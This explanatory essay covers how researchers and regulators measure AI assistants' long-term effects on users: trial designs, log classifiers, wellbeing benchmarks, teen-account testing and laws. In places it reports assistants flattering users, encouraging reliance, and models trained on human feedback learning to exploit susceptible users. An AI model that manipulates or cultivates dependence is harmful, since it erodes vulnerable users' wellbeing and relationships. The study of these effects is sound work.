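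Kirk and colleagues' survey schedule is worth copying. After each conversation, they asked participants how much they liked the AI. They measured attachment weekly, and health and social life, which change more slowly, monthly. They also measured behavior by letting participants choose whether to say goodbye to the AI. This choice doesn't depend on how a survey question is worded, but it also reflects politeness.

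### Tests without the assistant

Researchers test what people can still do alone by taking the assistant away and setting a task, as they did in the maths and programming trials. A year-long study would also need a test at the start, to distinguish skills people lost from skills they never had. The two tests should be different but equally hard, since people improve at a test they have seen before. Waiting a day between removing the assistant and giving the test would let any irritation pass, and paying for right answers would help keep people trying.

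The task should also be something the person used to do. Nadia, for example, could write a letter to a late-paying client in January and another in December, and graders could compare them without knowing which was which. It would make sense to test her with the assistant too, because she will normally have it.

### The price of giving it up

Economists often value a free product by asking how much people would need to be paid to go without it. Usually, a participant names the lowest sum she would accept for, say, four weeks without the assistant, and the researchers then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she is paid the amount offered and has to stop using the assistant. If it is lower, she keeps the assistant and gets nothing. She can't gain by exaggerating. If $50 would be enough but she says $80, she only misses offers between the two that she would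 have been glad to take.

The price a user asks for giving up the assistant for four weeks measures how much she wants to keep it, which may differ from how much good it does her. A translator who would lose $300 of work and a man who can't sleep without talking to the assistant might both ask for $300. Richer people will also tend to ask for more. If a user asks for less when asked again after the four weeks, that suggests she had overestimated how much she would miss it.

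Prices also affect who takes part in a trial. Zhao and colleagues' deactivation trial capped payments at $40 a week. A better-funded trial could pay some people much more and check whether the effect of stopping rises or falls with the price each person named.

### Asking users whether they are glad

Another approach is to wait and ask people whether they are glad they used the product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set such a test in *Sora 2*, a September 2025 blog post about the company's new app for making and sharing AI videos. He wrote that most users, looking back on the past six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without Sora. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and would close the app if it couldn't fix the problem.

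OpenAI does not appear to have published any results, although at the launch it promised to "periodically poll users on their wellbeing" (Fortune, 2025). On 24 March 2026, about a week before the earliest users would have reached six months, it announced that it was closing Sora. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the app's last day. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the closure to a narrower focus and a shortage of computing power. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) mentions complaints about deepfakes but no wellbeing findings. We therefore don't know whether Sora was passing OpenAI's test, and the closure isn't evidence either way.

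Naming a test, a deadline and a penalty was still unusually specific for a company. But even a pass would have been hard to interpret, partly because the result depends on who answers. Suppose 1,000 people start using an app and 600 give it up within six months, of whom 120 think it improved their lives. Of the 400 who stay, 280 think so. A poll of current users would find that 70% are better off, while a poll of everyone who started would find 40%. People would also have to compare their life with the one they would have had without the app. Nadia, for example, would have to guess how the year would have gone if she had kept ringing her sister.

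A more basic problem arises if the product has changed the person who judges it. Suppose we score Nadia's year out of 10 for closeness to her sister and for ease and quiet. With the assistant, the scores are 2 for closeness and 9 for ease. Without it, they would have been 8 and 4. In January she gives closeness 60% of the weight and ease 40%. By December the weights are 20% and 80%.

| | Year with the assistant | Year without it |
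|---|---|---|
| By her January priorities | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| By her December priorities | 7.6 | 4.8 |

In December Nadia sincerely says she is glad she used the assistant, but back in January she would have chosen the other year. A poll at the end of the year records only the bottom row, which reflects priorities the assistant helped to produce. Altman seems willing to accept this. He wrote that if someone truly just wants to "doom scroll and be angry", Sora would help with that, as long as the user thought the time well spent. An app that taught people to enjoy angry scrolling would meet that condition.

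To judge a year with an assistant by the priorities people had before it, researchers can ask them at the start what matters to them and keep the answers. They can also use a comparison group. If assistants are assigned at random, the people without one show roughly what everyone's priorities would have been at the end of the year without an assistant. Both groups could read descriptions of a year with an assistant and a year without one, unlabeled, and say which they would rather have. If the users mostly choose one and the comparison group mostly chooses the other, using an assistant has changed what people want. Deciding which group is right would still require a moral argument.

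Researchers can learn more by asking people to predict how a two-week break from the assistant will go, and to rate the assistant before, during and after it. If someone expects to be miserable but enjoys the break, her earlier praise for the assistant was based partly on a wrong prediction. If she is distressed for three days and then fine, she probably missed a habit more than a continuing benefit. If her approval drops during the break and recovers within a week of resuming, her rating depends on whether she is currently using the assistant, and neither rating should automatically take priority. Steady approval throughout would be only mildly reassuring, because two weeks won't undo a year of change. Nadia, for example, would probably spend the break enjoying her quiet evenings.

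### Classifiers run on logs

Developers can also use a language model as a classifier to search conversations for warning signs. Phang and colleagues made about 36 million classifications this way, far more than any survey could collect. The method also doesn't rely on users to remember or admit anything.

The system worked in two stages. Five broad classifiers checked whether a conversation suggested loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or possible dependence. The system ran narrower checks, such as whether the assistant had used a pet name, only if a relevant broad classifier flagged the conversation. This saves computing, but the narrower checks are never run on conversations that the broad classifiers miss.

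Long conversations can also distort classifier results. In their trial, Phang and colleagues flagged a conversation if any message in it triggered a classifier. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will wrongly flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Heavy users could then look more emotional only because they talk for longer. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this. They had validated each classifier on only a small set of examples, and they present the results as descriptive statistics, not as precise judgements of individual conversations.

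Even an accurate classifier can analyze only what people type or say to the assistant. Nadia's tax chats, for example, contain no pet names or distress. Logs are much more useful when researchers can link them, with users' consent, to surveys of the same people. The MIT Media Lab also recommends combining usage data with controlled experiments.

### Tests that grade the model

Following people for a year is slow, so several groups test the assistants instead. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 models on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. A language model wrote thousands of messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 for each behaviour. Another model graded each reply, starting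 from 10 points and deducting for faults. In the learning test, for example, a student asks for guidance but not the answer, and a reply that gives the answer loses 7 points. Average scores ranged from 24% for clarifying questions to 42% for avoiding value manipulation.

Some of the scoring rules are debatable. A reply scores lower if it agrees to be the user's boyfriend or financial adviser, though a housebound man with no living friends might be better off if it agreed. The value-manipulation test gives the user odd values, such as caring about palindromes more than money, and checks whether the model pushes the user back toward valuing money. This is quite different from the slow drift in values that people worry assistants may cause. When 468 people graded a sample of the replies, their grades agreed only weakly (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The model's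 grades agreed more closely with the people's average (0.58), so the grading is fairly consistent, but people could still dispute what counts as supporting someone's agency.

Other benchmarks use longer conversations or different subjects. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated multi-turn conversations with ten models for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided undesirable ones in 53.1%, and did worst on learning and skills. The models' ranking changed with the weight given to each behaviour, so a developer could probably choose weights that ranked its own product higher.

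HumaneBench, from the organisation Building Humane Technology, covers 800 situations, including teenagers' worries about their bodies. It also tests how models behave when instructed to disregard wellbeing. According to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*, about two-thirds of the 15 models became harmful under that instruction. This result matters because companies that build products on a model write its instructions, but this test measures how easily a model can be misused more than how it normally behaves.

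OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) describes an open benchmark built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, but this one also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. Three weeks earlier, the research organisation Transluce had published an independent test of how models respond to crises, using over 50,000 simulated conversations and 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious danger but still sometimes struggled with fiction and role-play about suicide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce access to study how the models that evaluators usually test differ from the apps people use, which matters because a good score on a version no consumer sees would have limited value.

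These tests can catch a bad reply before it reaches a billion people, which no trial can do. But they score individual replies and don't measure how users fare over time. Nadia's assistant answered her tax questions correctly and politely, and would have scored well on nearly all of them. A reply that follows the rules better may not even help the person who gets it. In the study by Cao and colleagues, for example, students learned less when they got hints first.

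Medicine has made this mistake with more serious results. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign. The drugs did suppress them, but a randomised trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. Benchmark scores could mislead in the same way, so somebody needs to show that people given a higher-scoring assistant end up better off. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials of the behaviours they measure, and advise developers not to train assistants to score well on their benchmark.

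### How many people a trial needs

A common formula gives the number of people needed in each of two equal groups:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, which is why small trials so often find no effect.

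Measuring everyone at the start lets a trial use fewer people. If starting scores have a correlation of r with final scores, adjusting for them multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r². At r = 0.7, this factor is 0.51, so the trial needs about half as many people.

| Effect to detect | No starting measure | r = 0.7 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.10 | about 1,570 | 800 | 1,180 |
| d = 0.20 | 392 | 200 | 294 |

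The last column matters for long studies, because a score from January usually predicts February better than it predicts December.

Detecting rare harms requires far larger trials. Suppose 0.15% of people develop severe emotional attachment in ordinary use, and a new version doubles that to 0.3%. A trial would need about 15,600 people in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting the increase. Among a billion users, 1.5 million more people would develop severe attachment.

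### What can go wrong over a year

Dropout can bias a comparison even when both groups lose the same number of people. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in each group are lonely, and the assistant has no effect on loneliness. In the assistant group, 150 of the lonely people stop answering surveys. In the other group, 150 people leave at random. Both groups have lost 15%, but 18% of the people who remain in the assistant group are lonely, compared with 30% in the other, so the assistant appears to reduce loneliness. Researchers should therefore keep surveying people who stop following the study's instructions, and pay extra to reach some of those who stop responding.

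Random assignment doesn't make volunteers representative of the population. People who would refuse to go a day without an assistant will rarely join a trial that might take it away.

The assistant will change during the study. In Sturgeon and colleagues' tests, the Claude 3.5 models scored as high as 94% for maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. A person who started a year-long trial with one and finished with the other would have had two very different treatments. Researchers can freeze one version, as Kirk and colleagues did with an open model, but after a year it would be badly out of date. They can instead test whatever product people would be using anyway, record each version, and start participants in waves a few months apart. If everyone started together, researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of ten months' use from the effect of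 a new model released in the tenth month.

People with no exposure to AI are also getting harder to find. About half of American adults say they don't use chatbots, but search engines and email programs now include AI, and people who still avoid it may be unusual in other ways. Most trials can realistically compare only more use with less, so they will tend to underestimate the effect of having an assistant at all.

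Finally, the effects spread to other people. Nadia's sister, who never signed up for anything, also lost a weekly conversation. If both sisters joined a trial and only Nadia's sister had to give up AI, she might ring Nadia more often. Nadia would then have more company despite keeping her assistant, and the difference between the groups would shrink. Assigning whole families or groups of friends to the same arm of the trial reduces this problem but requires more people. For groups of four whose scores correlate at 0.2, the trial needs 1.6 times as many. Even then, it can't detect a change in the habits of a whole society, such as people coming to think it rude to ask a friend something an assistant could answer.

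### A feasible year-long trial

A trial could recruit adults who rarely or never use assistants and randomly divide them into three groups. One group would get a free subscription to an ordinary assistant for a year. Another would get the same assistant, instructed to disagree when it has reason to, let people try a task first when they want to learn it, avoid inviting a personal bond, and mention other people who might help. The comparison group would get a gift of equal value, be asked not to start using an assistant during the trial, and get a free subscription afterward. This would measure what happens when people start using an assistant, which paying existing users to stop can't quite do.

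Not everyone will comply. Suppose 70% of those offered a subscription use it regularly, and 20% of the comparison group start using an assistant anyway. The offer then changes the behaviour of only half the people, so an effect of 0.20 on them becomes an average difference of 0.10 between the groups. If starting scores correlate at 0.6 with final scores and a quarter of people drop out, the trial needs about 1,340 people in each group, or 4,000 in all.

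At the start, participants would take the WHO-5, the UCLA scale and tests of a few everyday skills, and record what they want from the coming year. Each would also name two people close to them who agree to report twice a year, in a short survey, how often they talk. Nadia's sister, for example, might notice that the calls had stopped even if Nadia didn't. Participants would repeat the main questionnaires every three months and the skills tests at the end. The researchers would publish their four main outcomes in advance, one each for wellbeing, social contact, skills and preferences. Because they would be testing four outcomes, they would use a stricter threshold for significance.

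In the thirteenth month, a randomly chosen half of the people with subscriptions would stop using the assistant for four weeks. They would rate it and name their price before, during and after the break, while the other half answered the same questions without stopping. Outside researchers would hold the data, with a clinician on call and a rule for ending the trial early if people were coming to harm. At the same time, the developer would run its classifiers on ordinary users' conversations to look for cases too rare to show up among 4,000 people.

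The study would cost about $1.8 million during the year, assuming $20 a month for each subscription, gifts of the same value for the comparison group and $200 for each participant's time. The comparison group's later subscriptions and the researchers' salaries would be extra.

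## What developers and lawmakers do about long-term effects

Nobody has run a year-long trial of that kind, so developers and lawmakers have acted on weaker evidence. They have focused on emergencies, children and emotional attachment, and few of their measures would have affected Nadia.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish long documents on how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as the immediate request. The document says Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people go back to because it does them good.

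Anthropic accepts some reliance on its assistant, Claude, and its main test is whether the user would endorse that reliance on reflection. A user who asks for a working program may not want to learn to code, so Claude can simply write it, but it should help differently if she has said she wants to learn. If a user comes to Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it and also help them find support elsewhere in their life.

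OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". In October 2025 the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties". Under this section, ChatGPT should support a user's connections with the wider world, even if the user thinks of ChatGPT as a companion, and should avoid language that could add to isolation or emotional reliance. The Spec also rules out flattery and bars the model from pursuing OpenAI's revenue as a goal of its own.

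OpenAI's rule on real-world ties is easier to check than Anthropic's test, because a grader can read a reply and see whether it invites the user to depend on ChatGPT. Anthropic's test covers more, including skills, but applying it means guessing what the user would endorse on reflection. In January, Nadia would have endorsed asking an assistant about tax deadlines but not speaking to her sister only twice a year. An assistant that knew only about her tax question could not have raised the issue of her sister. By December she would endorse both, so the test also needs a rule for whether her January or December judgment counts.

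Models don't always meet the aims these documents describe. In December 2025, a month before Anthropic published this version of the constitution, Claude was still writing some users' romantic messages dozens of times in one conversation. Anthropic's account of how it protects users' wellbeing focuses on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. Evaluators can test for these in a transcript more easily than they can for a friendship that fades over a year.

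### The October 2025 retraining

OpenAI announced that it had retrained GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, when it published its estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI trained the model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT, and that clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says he likes talking to AIs more than to real people. The retrained model thanks him and replies that it is there to add to the good things people give him, not replace them.

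OpenAI estimated that undesired replies had fallen by 65–80% across several kinds of sensitive conversation, including about 80% for emotional reliance. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about reliance, its automated grader passed 97% of the new model's replies, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians found only 42% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

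All of these figures measure the model's replies rather than their effect on users. A lonely man who is told that other people matter too may call his brother, ignore the advice, or start spending his evenings on a companion app that never mentions the subject. OpenAI's count improves by the same amount in each case. To learn whether users became less dependent, the company could have given the new model to a random half of them a few months early and surveyed both groups.

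### Safeguards in the product

ChatGPT reminds users to take breaks during long sessions, which OpenAI says helps keep their use intentional. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a reminder lets a user's considered self end a session that their impulsive self would have continued. Reminders should therefore help people who have lost track of time, but not people who have decided to stay. They also do nothing for people who become attached while using an assistant for only a few minutes a day, as some did in the month-long trial of warm and cool assistants.

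Pointing users towards other people is a more direct response to displacement. It works best when the assistant knows who those people are and the user has a reason to want them. A grieving widower might well take the suggestion to call his daughter. If Nadia asked for a filing deadline and the assistant told her to ask her sister, she would be justifiably annoyed. None of the trials described so far tested whether such suggestions lead users to contact anyone.

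Tutoring modes, such as ChatGPT's Study mode and Gemini's guided learning, offer hints and questions instead of answers. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school trial seems to have prevented a loss in learning, but users of commercial products can usually switch to an ordinary chatbot, which students in the trial couldn't do.

Developers also let adults adjust an assistant's tone. ChatGPT users, for example, can choose a personality and turn its warmth up or down. People who find the default cloying can easily change it, but people may also choose flattery, as just over half did in Ibrahim and colleagues' blind comparison. The default still matters, especially for users who never open the settings.

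Accounts for teenagers combine several of these safeguards with parental controls and stricter rules about what the model may say. An outside group tested one such product before and after its launch, so the evidence on how well the safeguards work is unusually detailed.

### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, a set of features and restrictions for accounts it believes belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's use of technology, tested it through its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch, and rates the product an "unacceptable risk".

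Testers gave ChatGPT 40 homework assignments on each of two accounts. With Study mode off, it suggested switching to Study mode in 91% of cases but still completed all 80 assignments. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of them. With Study mode on, it often offered a button marked "Show me the answer". Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in Study mode, but a teenager can leave the mode by deleting "@study" from a message.

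OpenAI told Axios that this exit is intentional. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company chose a flexible design over a parental lock after consulting education experts and teenagers. This design is defensible for a 17-year-old who already understands the method and wants to check a result, but it offers much less protection to a student with an essay due in 15 minutes, who has the strongest motive to copy.

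Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions in which they spread almost 400 prompts over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a chat, so a teenager who starts a new chat for each subject could go all evening without seeing one.

Under OpenAI's rules for under-18s, the model should not suggest that it has feelings for the user. ChatGPT reliably refused romantic and sexual role-play, but it still talked much like a friend. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to it too much, it acknowledged their concern and then told her, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It had written the same sentence before the launch. It reliably suggested a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely did so when the worry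 was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

The two sides disagree most about crises. Psychiatrists had judged that 201 of the prompts called for a referral. Among replies to these prompts, the share naming a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, while the share encouraging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. More than a quarter of the replies after the launch named no hotline, professional or other medical resource. OpenAI responds that, according to its own, larger data, under-18s received hotline information more often over the same period. Both could be right, since the testers' scripts may not closely match what teenagers usually write.

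Testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, for up to an hour each, without triggering an alert to the linked parent. OpenAI says much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which takes about three hours. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that some accounts had been linked for longer than that, so OpenAI's explanation could account for many of the missing alerts, but not all.

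Testers posing as young teenagers used adult ChatGPT accounts for seven days, and the age-prediction system never moved them to the teenage version, even when they gave their age as 13. OpenAI says a prediction can take up to two weeks. The test was therefore too short to show that the system fails, but it does show that a 13-year-old can use the adult version for at least a week.

The comparison before and after the launch is also uncertain because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model during those weeks. The testers also didn't measure how consistently their scorers agreed. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, though here that would be a reason to expect leniency. The tests show what the product allows, but finding out how it affects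 teenagers would require following some of them over time.

### The law in December 2026

California has two laws on "companion chatbots". Their shared definition extends beyond companion apps to any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum warns in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that compliance may depend on subjective judgements, such as when repeated contact becomes a relationship.

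The older law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break (LegiScan, *Bill Text*).

Governor Newsom signed the newer law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit children will have to limit them by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. They must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's use of past conversations in new ones, with some exceptions to the latter for users aged 16 and 17. Only a parent can change these settings.

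Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, praising the child excessively, discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to come back often. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. These rules match what Kirk and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues studied much more closely than SB 243's do. The time limits have less support, since those trials found effects at a few minutes a day. The memory rule is partly meant to stop long histories from weakening a chatbot's safety measures. It looks less useful for reducing attachment, because Kirk and colleagues found that memory made no difference to how much people liked the AI.

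SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own limits don't start until 1 July. Going by the text alone, neither law will require break reminders for children in California during those six months.

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, protects adults too. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal users. They must also tell all users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, including by remembering the user and asking unprompted questions about feelings, so it may not apply to ordinary assistants. The reminder is also unnecessary for most users, because few mistake an AI for a human. The people who grew attached in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew that they were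 talking to an AI.

China's rules on human-like interactive services took effect on 15 July 2026. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that they apply to systems that imitate human personality in continuous emotional interaction, and that they restrict content that could push minors towards unsafe behaviour, extreme emotions or harmful habits. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the risks that prompted the rules. The consultation draft of December 2025 barred providers from making the replacement of social contact a design goal, and required them to assess how dependent users had become and intervene in cases of addiction. To detect dependence, a provider would have to monitor its users' emotions closely, which would seriously intrude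 on their privacy.

The European Union's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that substantially impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made. It applies only if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm, which can include harm that builds up over time.

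The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to techniques that a system learns in training without anyone intending it, including by gaming human feedback. The models that Williams and colleagues trained fit this description, because they learned to find and exploit susceptible users. But a regulator would still have to show, in the same case, that a system used such a technique, distorted someone's decision and caused significant harm. Nadia's assistant answered her questions correctly, so the ban doesn't apply to it.

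| Law | Status | Effects it addresses | Effects it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force | Suicidal crises; long sessions for known minors | Adults' dependence, lost skills, replaced contact |
| California, SB 1119 | Main duties from July 2027 | Children's emotional dependence, flattery and heavy use | All effects on adults; copied homework within the time limit |
| New York companion law | In force | Suicidal crises; mistaking a companion for a person | Attachment in users who know it is an AI; lost skills |
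| China's rules | In force | Risks from emotional interaction, especially for minors | Practical reliance and lost skills |
| EU manipulation ban | In force | Preference shifts caused by harmful manipulation | Gradual change without manipulation |

None of the five deals with deskilling. A legislator would struggle to write a rule about it, because an assistant that does a task well when asked deskills one user and frees another from a chore.

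### The paternalism objection

Adults may reasonably ask why a company or a government should decide how attached they can become to a chatbot. Many asked this when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. OpenAI had already withdrawn the most flattering version of GPT-4o that April. Users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

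OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and users protested again. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but that could have been several hundred thousand people.

The protesters had a good case on some points. Their distress was real and immediate, while the benefit of moving them to a less warm model was unproven. Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions did no measurable harm to people's emotional or social health on average. Some housebound or bereaved users may have had no one to talk to except GPT-4o. OpenAI had also designed the manner that people grew attached to, so it bore some responsibility for how it took it away.

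The protests are weak evidence about whether GPT-4o was good for users, because people protest when they lose something they want, whether it was harmful or as good for them as an excellent doctor. OpenAI's choices had also helped to produce the preference for GPT-4o, much as the assistant produced Bob's taste for conspiracy theories. But the same would be true of any preference users later formed for GPT-5, since any manner a developer gives its assistant will influence people.

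A better argument for intervening is that a minority of users come to serious harm. Most of the chats that Moore and colleagues collected from people in delusional spirals were with GPT-4o. If a warm model slightly benefits many people but contributes to serious harm in a few, a developer may be right to withdraw it even if most of its users object. To judge that, the developer would need to know how many people are in each group, and nobody has good numbers for either.

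Some measures avoid most of the conflict by leaving the choice to the user. An assistant could ask a new user which skills she wants to keep practising, and hold back full answers only for those. It could also ask every few months whether she is using it more than she would like. Sam Altman made a similar point in August 2025, when he wrote that it would be bad if users were nudged away from their longer-term wellbeing, "however they define it". The feedback notes in Maier and colleagues' trial also left the choice to the user. Such measures do little once a user has come to want what the assistant supplies, but an assistant that asks early can keep a record of what she wanted before.

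### The commercial pressure towards engagement

A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in the same revenue however often she writes, and frequent messages cost more to answer. A developer that relies on subscriptions therefore mainly needs her not to cancel. But a developer that sells advertising, as OpenAI now does in ChatGPT, gets another chance to show an advert with every extra conversation.

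Growth targets have the same effect. In October 2025, OpenAI announced its retraining on emotional reliance. According to The New York Times, the head of ChatGPT told staff that month that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company can honestly pursue both growth and less emotional reliance, but when the two conflict, it will see a drop in usage within days, even if it never finds out that users' friendships have improved.

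Requests for user feedback can also appear at bad moments. In one of the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, a simulated teenager who had gone four days without sleep and was hearing voices was asked which of two ChatGPT replies she preferred.

A developer that restrains its own product risks losing users to a rival that doesn't, which is an argument for rules that apply to all developers. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported SB 1119. A large company may also be able to afford compliance more easily than a small one, although the law exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its audits until 2032.

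According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards and the encouragement of "increased engagement, usage, or response rates" for adults as well as children. Legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. SB 1119 brings back part of it, but only for users under 18.
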